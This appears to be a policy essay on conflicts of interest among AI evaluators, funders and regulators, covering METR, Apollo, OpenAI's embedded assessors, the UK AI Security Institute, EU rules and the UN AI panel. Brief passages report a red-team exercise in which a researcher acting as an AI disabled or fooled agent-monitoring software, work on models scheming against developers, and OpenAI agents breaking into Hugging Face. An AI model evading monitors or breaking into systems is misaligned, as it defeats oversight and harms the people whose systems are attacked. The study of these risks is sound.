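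METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests, suggested that the risk was low. It would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence. METR published its original review alongside a version updated in anticipation of Anthropic's corrections, with an appendix on the differences.

This review is good evidence that METR will criticise a company it depends on. It is also some evidence that evaluators can criticise a company without losing access, because Anthropic gave METR much more access five months later. But the review was a fairly mild test, because Anthropic had already released the model and METR accepted the conclusion that mattered most to the business. A harder test would come if an evaluator publicly said, a week before a model's launch, that it was too dangerous to release.

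### Evaluators that charge a fee

Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme, meaning that they covertly work against their developers to pursue their own goals. It takes the opposite view from METR on payment. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo says it generally asks its clients to pay a fair market price. It wants evaluation to become a functioning industry like other, larger ones, and thinks evaluators should be paid fairly until a better system exists.

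Apollo has rules to limit the resulting conflict. It does not accept fees that depend on the outcome, and it takes no grants or investments from a company it evaluates. Anyone with a financial interest in the company must stay out of the evaluation. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors. It says that some decline and that payment never depends on the results.

There is a reasonable case for fees. Donations are unpredictable, and a donor who worries about catastrophe or owns AI shares has interests too. A company that profits from a risky product should arguably pay to have it tested. Fees can also support more evaluators than philanthropists are willing to fund, and companies would have less excuse for not using an evaluator if they had more qualified ones to choose from.

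The objection is that a fee can be fixed in advance while the next contract is not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company pays an evaluator $1 million a year and would normally be expected to do so for another five years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 30%, the expected cost to the evaluator is:

(0.30 − 0.10) × $5 million = $1 million

The report costs the evaluator a year's fee on average, even though no payment depends on its findings. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that rely on large AI companies for revenue may "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. An evaluator with many clients would have less to fear from losing one, but only a handful of companies develop the most capable models.

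Some evaluators also have investors to satisfy. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of how well models do industry-specific tasks, raised $40 million in August 2026 and has grown from eight employees to about 30 in a year. Its investors presumably expect it to keep growing, which could make it more reluctant to offend a large customer.

METR avoids this incentive by refusing a fee, but OpenAI still has control over what it publishes. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require assessors to get its written approval before they publish, so an unpaid evaluator could face the same veto as a paid one. The excerpts also treat the output of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement as confidential. OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and gives METR's report on GPT-5 as an example. METR also chooses to keep some things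 private. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's policy of assigning information, including its funding and its relationships with AI companies, to six levels of secrecy.

### Past and future employers

METR needs people who understand how companies train their models, and most people with that knowledge work for those companies or could. Barnes writes in a fundraising post that METR competes directly with AI companies for staff and that the companies' pay keeps rising. A METR researcher could therefore often take a better-paid job at a company she is evaluating. This matters even if she has no offer, as long as she thinks she may want such a job one day.

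A past job influences evaluators less predictably than the hope of a future one. Some former employees remain loyal to their old company and others leave angry with it, and Barnes's history suggests criticism rather than loyalty. The hope of a future job is more likely to bias evaluators in the company's favor, because people are unlikely to embarrass a company they want to work for. That makes it the clearer conflict by Bero and Grundy's tests. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, complains that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluations, overlooks both recent employment and pending job offers.

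Evaluators can also be tied to companies by friendship. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Evaluators also have ties to each other. Bak-Coleman points out that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to the evaluator Transluce. If a company hires both organisations and they reach the same conclusion, that may be somewhat weaker evidence than if they had no ties to each other.

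Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of complex systems and has worked in nuclear safety, defends some of these ties. He told NPR that evaluators need expertise, so their careers have probably overlapped with those of the people they assess. He is surely right that a rule against all former employees would exclude many of the best candidates. But making evaluators wait before they take a job at a company they have just assessed would not deprive the evaluation of any expertise.

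### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company with continuing access to its systems and records, instead of receiving a model for a few days before release. METR tried something similar in early 2026 at Anthropic, where a METR researcher spent several weeks testing the software that monitors AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). If the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. An outsider with access only to the finished model could not have made these findings.

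On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that AI companies give embedded evaluators "employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By the end of the month, six companies including Google and Meta had also signed a voluntary White House accord, agreeing to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges, but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

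The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), tried to settle the terms before the companies did. Its signatories, who include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, set five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings.
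2. A company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree in public.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to limited redactions, and to speak directly to the company's board.
4. The company should not retaliate against them for unflattering conclusions, and their funding should survive such conclusions.
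5. They should have the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, including private conversations with employees.

The letter focuses on access and editorial control. It does not forbid companies from paying their evaluators, so Apollo's fees could be acceptable under it.

Anthropic's first embedded partner would have more trouble. In mid-September the company announced that staff from Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would test its safeguards from inside Anthropic. Anthropic pays for this work directly. Accenture has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the potential conflict. If that deal is significant, the arrangement breaks the letter's rule on other business. The evaluation fee may be tiny for Accenture, but the firm could still want to protect the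 larger commercial relationship. Anthropic has acknowledged that there is no settled way to fund evaluators, and would prefer pooled or government money in the long term.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to the letter. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October, Anthropic said it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They can publish without prior approval, although Anthropic can redact material such as customer data and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that they can also tell readers what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether they think the removal was justified. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, for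 example, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and still needs permission to publish.

METR's experience suggests that evaluators now have some bargaining power, although Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". METR's earlier agreements gave companies a veto over some reports. In the spring of 2026, companies could no longer veto its report but could leave silently. By October, Anthropic had given up its right to block publication altogether. METR would embarrass Anthropic by walking out, because a company that has publicly promised outside scrutiny needs a respected evaluator to provide it. SecureBio seems to have much less leverage.

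Anthropic compares its system to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks, and Bak-Coleman sees a resemblance to resident inspectors at nuclear plants. But those inspectors have legal authority, so a bank or a plant cannot remove them, whereas Anthropic could still end METR's access. Embedding gives the evaluator much better evidence, but working at the company every day may also strengthen personal ties with its staff, and it is harder to write a damning report about people one knows well.

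### OpenAI's first four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. It promised them access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The table compares the terms with METR's at Anthropic, drawing on Mother Jones and on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements.

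| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Redactions in a few fixed categories |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; perhaps its monitoring later | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could subvert their developers unnoticed | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to |
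| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Critics said this fell well short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. Mother Jones, which disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI could in many cases approve each member of the evaluators' teams. Mowshowitz pointed out that the evaluators could not read OpenAI's internal messages and that none of them would check whether it followed its own safety rules. He still welcomed the agreements because OpenAI had made them voluntarily and had chosen credible partners.

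Some of the terms protect the evaluators quite well. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. OpenAI can therefore keep an awkward fact out of the report by refusing to confirm it, but Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI refused.

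Goodfire is the most complicated case of the four. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model as it produces an answer. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, invested in Goodfire in 2025. The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. As a shareholder, Anthropic might gain if Goodfire reported bad news about OpenAI, while OpenAI would prefer good news. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's founders care about more than money, though they could still accept a later offer.

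Anthropic's investment in Goodfire would break the Evaluator Forum's rule against ownership by AI companies only if "owned" includes a minority stake, but readers of Goodfire's findings would still want to know about it. The work OpenAI has asked Goodfire to do is a larger problem. Goodfire's researchers will help debug training runs and improve alignment, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own staff, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may be the most useful of the four projects for making models safer, but it isn't an independent assessment in the sense that METR's or Apollo's is. OpenAI weakens the term "independent assessment" by applying it to all four.

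### The dismissals at OpenAI

Between Altman's pledge and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reports. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was committed to embedding outside assessors.

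The two versions may describe the same conduct. An employee who gave an evaluator a confidential document could call it helping with a safety assessment, while the company could call it mishandling sensitive information. Outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised. All three had worked closely on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to Mowshowitz, so they had more reason than most employees to be in contact with evaluators, and more opportunities to break a rule.

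They later criticised the November agreements for making it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted. Balesni also recalled that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, even though Altman had already promised them much more. These witnesses are well informed, but they had just lost their jobs and have their own grievance against the company.

Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, the remaining employees may now tell evaluators less. An evaluator inside a company relies on its staff to explain which records matter and where to look for problems, and those staff depend on the company for their salaries and often for valuable shares. The Evaluator Forum's letter asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators, but doesn't ask them to protect employees who talk to evaluators in the same way. Anthropic has partly addressed this by encouraging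 its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. A written rule on what employees may share would protect them better and make it easier to tell a leak from an honest answer to an evaluator's question.

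## Governments that fund safety research, test models and write rules

A government can avoid several of the ties that make evaluators like METR dependent on AI companies. It can pay its testers out of taxes and pass a law that forces a company to give them access, and it seldom owns AI shares. But it has conflicts of interest too, which come mostly from its other duties. It may buy the company's software for its own offices, decide how strictly to regulate the company, and want it to invest in the country.

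Australia's government had several of these duties in April 2026, when its prime minister and industry minister were about to meet Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In a brief released under freedom of information law, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) told ministers that one aim of the meeting was to "encourage Anthropic's investment and operations in Australia". The department also contains Australia's AI Safety Institute. An official there who found a safety problem in an Anthropic model would know that ministers were seeking the company's investment. Seeking investment is a normal job for an industry department, and the brief is not evidence that anyone softened a safety finding.

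### Five public roles

A government can fund safety research, test models, write rules, buy AI systems and promote its country's AI industry. Some pairs of these roles conflict more than others.

| Roles | How one could distort the other |
|---|---|
| Tester and promoter | A harsh result could put off a company that ministers want to attract |
| Rule-maker and promoter | Ministers may weaken or delay a rule to win investment |
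| Tester and customer | A bad result would embarrass the department that bought the model |
| Rule-maker and customer | Officials may go easy on a supplier they cannot easily replace |
| Grant-maker and rule-maker | Officials may fund researchers who are likely to support the rule they want |
| Grant-maker and tester | An institute may not want to offend a company that contributes to its grants |

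Testing and rule-making conflict much less, because a regulator needs evidence about the models it regulates. But an agency that has approved a model may be slow to publish test results showing that the approval was a mistake.

Funding safety research and promoting industry can support each other. UK officials argued in a July 2025 press release, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, that solving alignment would remove "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption" and keep Britain competitive. A minister who believes this has a reason to fund good alignment research even if he cares only about growth. He has less reason to welcome a test that delays a product launch or research that recommends building less AI.

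An industrial policy meets Bero and Grundy's tests for a conflict of interest, though it might look like a mere belief, which they would not count as one. The policy usually pushes towards leniency, it can affect everything a department funds, and a government could in theory remove the conflict by giving promotion and testing to separate bodies. The United States made a similar separation for nuclear power in the 1970s, when Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry, and gave regulation to a new agency.

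### The UK institute as a tester

The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models, often before their release, and funds outside research. It began in June 2023 as a government taskforce, later became the AI Safety Institute, and took its present name in February 2025.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AI Security Institute staff wrote before the institute's latest change of name, sets a high standard for outside evaluators. It argues that outside evaluations often have legitimacy through their "independence and absence of conflicts of interest", and support public confidence by eliminating both real and perceived conflicts.

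The institute also wants a version of each model without the usual safeguards, permission to train the model further, regular discussions with the company's technical staff and enough time to test the model before launch. It would like guarantees that companies will not record its tests. No British law forces AI companies to provide these things, so the institute depends on them for access, as a private evaluator does.

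The institute has one good safeguard, which medicine adopted long ago. Before it receives a model, it writes down its methods, how it will score the results and what kind of headline claims it expects to make, and its research directors and outside advisers can comment on the plan. This leaves less room to change a test after an awkward result. But the institute describes only an internal review, with no public register, so readers cannot compare the plan with the report.

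### Who pays for the Alignment Project

The institute's pooled fund for alignment research, the Alignment Project, has given more than £27 million to over 60 projects. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the fund has 16 backers:

- **Public and research bodies:** the UK institute itself, its Canadian and Australian counterparts, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, UK Research and Innovation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which pays for high-risk research.
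- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS).
- **Philanthropies and investors:** Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy.

OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. AWS promised up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. Anthropic also provides computing, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the total but gave an individual figure only for OpenAI, so the companies' overall share is unclear.

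Companies that give computing credits may gain customers as well as goodwill. A researcher who builds her experiments on AWS may keep using it after the credits run out, and the credits probably cost AWS less than their list price.

### Who chooses the grants

The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describes a two-stage selection process. Staff called research sponsors first judged short proposals on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. Shortlisted applicants then worked with a sponsor for several weeks on a full proposal, which a separate panel reviewed before a selection board made the decision. The institute kept sponsors off the panel to avoid "advocacy bias" and said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage. Applicants had to declare any other funding and could not spend the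 grant on lobbying. More than 800 applications led to 101 full proposals and 60 grants.

These rules protect the fund more from an over-friendly sponsor than from its own backers. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria". A corporate funder could use this right to back work that helps its own products and leave the rest to others. It is unclear which funders have used it, or how much their scores counted.

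OpenAI joined after the institute had vetted the proposals. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's grant did not influence the selection and only allowed the institute to fund more of the projects that reviewers liked. The timing makes this believable, but it does not show whether Anthropic and AWS, which backed the fund from the start, influenced the selection.

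Companies don't appear to have steered the resulting grants towards their immediate needs. The grants cover mathematics, economics and cognitive science, among other fields. One group, led by economists from Yale and MIT, is studying how rules and incentives could help people control AI systems. Another, at Stanford, is trying to make the training of models more predictable, which would be more directly useful to companies. However, any steering would show up in a comparison with the 41 shortlisted proposals that the fund rejected, and nobody outside the fund can make that comparison.

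The fund's advisers also have ties to AI organizations. The AI Security Institute says they "guide the direction and research focus" of the project. They include a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. Transformer pointed out that another adviser, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board. The project's website introduces him only as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

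Yoshua Bengio, who leads the UK-supported International AI Safety Report, also advises the fund. One of its first 60 grants went to LawZero, a non-profit he founded. Bengio may have had no part in that decision, since reviewers and a board choose the grants under the published process. But in its announcement, the institute named him as LawZero's founder without disclosing that he advises the fund or whether he had stayed out of the discussion.

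### Whether a tester should take a company's money

The institute tests models from companies that pay into its research fund, and there is a reasonable case for allowing this. OpenAI's money goes to outside researchers who are not assessing any particular OpenAI model, not to the institute's testers. The government funds the institute's own budget, so the testers' jobs do not depend on another donation. Refusing OpenAI's money would have meant roughly 12 fewer projects, at the fund's average grant of about £450,000.

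The argument against the donation is that it gives the institute another reason to stay on good terms with a company it judges. If its testers found a dangerous flaw in a new OpenAI model a month before its managers planned to ask the company for a second donation, the managers might prefer to raise the flaw privately rather than report it publicly, even if nobody mentioned the money. The donation therefore creates at least a perceived conflict of interest, and under the institute's own standard, outside evaluators should be free of perceived conflicts.

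The donation seems a smaller problem than the institute's dependence on companies for access to their models. The institute could keep testing without the £5.6 million, but it could not test OpenAI's unreleased models if the company stopped sharing them. The institute may also have little hope of another donation for now. It said that applications for the next round would open in the summer, but now says on its website that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

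However, this conflict would have been fairly easy to avoid. For an earlier scheme, the AI Security Institute let two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, lead the selection of 20 grants, with help from more than 150 external reviewers. If one of them had collected the companies' money for the Alignment Project, the institute could have given scientific advice without asking a company it tests for a donation.

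### Ian Hogarth's shares and Matt Clifford's job

Officials can bring their own conflicts of interest into a public body. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, owned shares in several AI companies when he became chair of the taskforce in June 2023. The government said at the time that he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make those models safe.

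*Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) shows that Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, in the AI safety company Conjecture and in Lakera, which makes security tools for AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, which Anthropic now pays to test its safeguards, although officials did not think the company fell within the taskforce's work. He kept his shares in Stability AI, which makes image generators, but arranged to receive no personal gain from them.

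Hogarth had to sell his shares at their price on the day he became chair, rather than on the day he sold them. This was a clever rule, because private shares can take months to sell and he would otherwise have profited if his work as chair had raised their value. Given how much Anthropic is now worth, he probably gave up a lot of money by taking the job.

Hogarth was still a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, but agreed to stay out of its decisions about companies within the institute's scope. He could still hold a small, passive interest in such companies through a collective fund. He also had to stay out of government purchases from companies in which he had a financial interest, and could not share confidential information with his other businesses. Few people who knew AI start-ups as well as he did would have owned no shares in them, so selling the shares looks like a better answer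 than ruling him out.

Matt Clifford's case was harder to manage. He chaired ARIA, one of the Alignment Project's public backers, and had written the government's plan for using AI. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* reports that in September 2026 he announced he was joining Anthropic to lead its work with governments outside North America. He intended to remain ARIA's chair.

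The science minister, McDonald (2026), later told Parliament that officials had known about the job since 31 July and had agreed that Clifford would withdraw from decisions that might benefit Anthropic and would not use ARIA's information to help it. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, was not satisfied. She asked the government, in a letter published by the UK Parliament, whether any conflict would be too large for recusal to solve.

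Clifford resigned within a week of his announcement, saying he did not want to distract from ARIA's work. He agreed to stay until 6 November for the handover, under stricter terms. During that time, ARIA could not form new partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the government every two weeks on how it was applying the safeguards.

Nothing suggests that Clifford had favoured Anthropic. But his conflict of interest was more serious than Hogarth's, because a job, unlike shares, cannot be sold, and his job was to win over governments like the one that had appointed him. ARIA funds AI research, so he would often have had to recuse himself. Even then, his colleagues would have known that their chair worked for Anthropic, which could have influenced their decisions.

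### Paul Christiano and the NIST grants

The American counterpart of the UK institute started inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. In March 2024 the news site VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Its anonymous sources said staff feared his links to effective altruism would damage the agency's objectivity. The department appointed him head of AI safety at the US institute the following month.

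On Bero and Grundy's account, Christiano's beliefs were an interest but not a conflict of interest. His career was a better reason for concern. He had worked on alignment at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit in which METR began. METR belongs to the consortium of outside organisations that NIST set up around the institute, so he would have done well to leave any decision about giving METR work or money to somebody else. Staff who objected to his whole outlook were asking for a leader who was neutral about how dangerous AI is, and it is hard to see how anyone with enough expertise could have been.

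NIST had faced a related complaint in December 2023, when leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to its director about grants the new institute planned to make. They were worried that NIST had not held an open competition or explained how it would choose the recipients. They also thought work on AI safety was often self-referential and had not received enough criticism from outside experts. Press reports linked the letter to RAND, a think tank that had helped with Biden's executive order, although the letter did not name it.

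The letter raised a fair question about procedure, but did not show that NIST had favoured anyone. If a small group of researchers mostly cite one another, an official can choose the most respected names in good faith and still hear only one school of thought. An open call makes that less likely because people outside the group can apply. The National Science Foundation's programme with Open Philanthropy used an open call.

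### The EU's rules for independent experts

Unlike the UK institute, the European Commission has the power under the EU's AI Act to test general-purpose AI models, demand access to them and fine their developers. It can also appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf. Its AI Office already pays for outside advice, including from METR.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, lets the Commission ask for the same access a developer's own employees have, set a deadline and make the developer switch off any logs that would track the tests. An expert who works for the Commission therefore depends much less on the developer's goodwill than METR or the UK institute does.

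Article 3 of the regulation deals with conflicts of interest. When the Commission assesses an expert's independence from AI developers, it must consider any "shared ownership, governance, management, personnel, or resources", along with contracts over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether it has appointed the expert before, presumably because someone who relies on the Commission for regular work may want to please it. The expert has to declare any interests and stay independent throughout the appointment. A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on these grounds only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves its point, which makes it difficult for a company to remove a critic.

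These rules leave the Commission a lot of discretion. For example, if it wanted METR to test an Anthropic model, it would presumably have to treat METR's free tokens and its office space at Anthropic as shared resources. But it only has to take shared resources into account, so it could still appoint METR.

Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, criticised an earlier draft of the regulation for being weaker than the EU's rules on medicines and food. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation. He wrote that the European Medicines Agency excludes experts who have worked for a drug company in the past three years, and that the European Food Safety Authority asks its experts to declare five years of interests. Both agencies publish their experts' declarations.

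Uuk accepted that few people are qualified to test advanced AI. He therefore proposed to let experts come straight from AI companies until August 2028, as long as they had cut all current ties. After that date, a conflict with any developer in the previous 12 months would disqualify an expert. He also wanted experts to wait 12 months after an evaluation before taking a job with a developer.

The final regulation requires a declaration of interests, which the draft did not. But Article 3 still has no waiting period for experts who want to join a developer after testing a model, and it does not require them to tell the Commission if they do. The regulation is stricter about the lawyers, economists and technical advisers whom a company sends to read the Commission's confidential file on it. They have to tell the Commission if they take a job with that company or a competitor within three years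 of the investigation.

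## The United Nations and other intergovernmental funders and panels

One government should find it harder to steer an intergovernmental body than its own national institute, because the other members want different things. But the body's experts and staff still need money, and the states, foundations and companies that provide it may care about the results. The main example in AI is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the United Nations set up to assess the technology's opportunities, risks and impacts. The UN also brings governments together to discuss AI, which gives it a stake in what the panel finds.

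### Dues, donations and borrowed staff

Member states of an intergovernmental body pay compulsory dues, known as assessed contributions. Dues for the UN's regular budget depend mainly on national income. From 2025 to 2027, the United States owes 22% of that budget, the maximum, and China owes about 20%. States can also make voluntary payments, as can foundations and companies if the body's rules allow it. Many donors earmark their payments for a stated purpose. A government or another employer may also lend the body a staff member and keep paying their salary.

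| Form of support | How the payer's preferences can get in |
|---|---|
| Assessed dues | A large payer can pay late or threaten to leave |
| Unrestricted donation | Managers may avoid annoying a donor who could stop giving |
| Earmarked contribution | The donor decides which subjects the body studies |
| Seconded staff | The employee may want to please the employer she will return to |

A donor's share of an agency's whole budget is a poor measure of its influence on a particular subject. If an agency receives $100 million in dues and a foundation adds $20 million for work on AI risk, the foundation provides only 17% of the agency's income but may be paying for all its work on AI risk. The foundation could affect what the agency says without seeing a draft, simply by choosing the subject. Another donor might have paid for a study of AI and jobs instead.

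UN agencies also have their own preferences. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that agencies with overlapping AI mandates compete for shrinking donations. He says they lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates at other agencies' expense and give advice based on self-serving readings of the rules.

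### The UN's interest in its own role

Member states created the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in one resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Dialogue is a forum where governments discuss AI with companies, academics and campaigners. It cannot make or enforce rules. The panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue, which held its first full session in Geneva in July 2026.

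If the panel finds that no country can handle the dangers of AI alone, governments have a reason to keep attending the Dialogue, and UN officials have a reason to ask for more money and staff. If it found that national regulators were coping well, both reasons would be weaker. The UN therefore has an institutional conflict of interest, even if none of its officials owns shares in AI companies.

Several of the panel's conclusions so far favour a larger role for the UN. In its preliminary report in July, the panel urged governments to cooperate more closely, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told them when it came out, "Do not wait." The panel also proposed a Global AI Fund that the UN would facilitate, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration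 But UN's Vision Entrenches It*. In September it published a brief on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", the purpose for which states founded the UN, according to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

The timing also suited the UN, as the panel released the brief in an advance unedited version while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. Oweke notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

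These conclusions could be right even though they help the UN. AI agents can act across borders, and a panel with no link to the UN might also have recommended cooperation. But a panel convened by the UN would probably recommend cooperation even if the evidence were weak, so its reasons should count for more than the recommendation itself.

Some of the brief's findings do little to advance the UN's interests. It does not predict a severe loss of control, and its most immediate lesson is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, a problem the company could fix without diplomatic help. The UN also keeps its officials at some distance from the work. According to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, the secretariat does not direct the science, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

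### How the UN chose the panel and who pays for it

The panel's main task is to summarise existing research on non-military AI. Under the Spanish text of the UN General Assembly resolution, *Mandato y modalidades para el establecimiento y funcionamiento del Panel Científico*, the panel's annual report should be relevant to policy but not prescriptive, and its members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. A proposal for a new fund seems close to the limits of that mandate.

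More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join. Inquirer reports that the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU), cultural agency (UNESCO) and digital office reviewed the candidates. Guterres then recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No more than two members could share a nationality.

The same three bodies provide staff for the panel's secretariat. All three have AI mandates to protect, so they might have preferred candidates who wanted the UN to do more, though nothing suggests that they did. The ITU also has ties to AI companies through a separate commission on AI, which Common Dreams reported in July 2026 that it was convening. Its members included Amazon's chief executive and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and it planned to meet in Geneva the day after the Dialogue ended. The commission has no authority over the panel, but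 the ITU might prefer that the panel not embarrass companies it wants as partners.

The member states did not give the panel much money. At a UN press conference, a reporter quoted the resolution's call for support "within existing resources and mandates", and Guterres answered that funding could be found. The preliminary report names the funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* objects that the report gives no amounts. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the four funders contribute similar sums or one provides nearly all the money.

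A UN official told reporters that the panel's members are unpaid, according to Citizen Portal. They therefore cannot profit from a bigger UN budget, but most need another income. Oweke counts four whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names Joelle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a scientist at a Microsoft lab. Google pays Barral, although she does not represent it on the panel. By Thompson's test of size, a full-time salary is among the largest secondary interests.

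Unpaid UN experts may also attract outside money for their research. UN Watch (2026), an advocacy group that often criticises the UN, claims to have found about $88 million in grants and other support for the UN's human rights experts, much of it from foundations. It says the experts' annual disclosures left out $11.8 million. Some gaps may have innocent explanations, such as a grant that covers several years. If the AI panel's members want research assistants that the UN cannot afford, a donor could easily offer to pay for them through a university.

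The UN requires panel members to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. Kahl (2026) writes in *One Expert, Many Seats*, a personal newsletter, that officials assessed these declarations before nominating anyone and agreed on remedies, including recusal, where necessary. Readers of the panel's preliminary report cannot see the declarations.

The resolution did not settle how the panel should make its other rules. For the UN-backed climate and biodiversity panels, an assembly of member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest, and a smaller group applies them. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that the AI panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to do both. This keeps governments from writing rules that protect their own candidates, but it also means the panel's leaders write the rules on their own conflicts.

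### The Byline Times report

Four days after the panel published its brief on OpenAI, the British outlet Byline Times accused the panel of lacking independence. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) claims that the panel has close ties to "donors who financed the AI giants they have assessed", meaning OpenAI and Anthropic. The headline quotes only the word "conflicts" from the UN.

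The UN's procedure provides for recusal, so it assumes that some members will have conflicts. In acknowledging conflicts, the UN may only have confirmed that members had declared interests and that officials had dealt with them under its rules. It would be much more serious if a member had hidden a tie, or had helped to assess a company despite a conflict that called for recusal. The headline is consistent with both cases, so it is not evidence for the more serious one.

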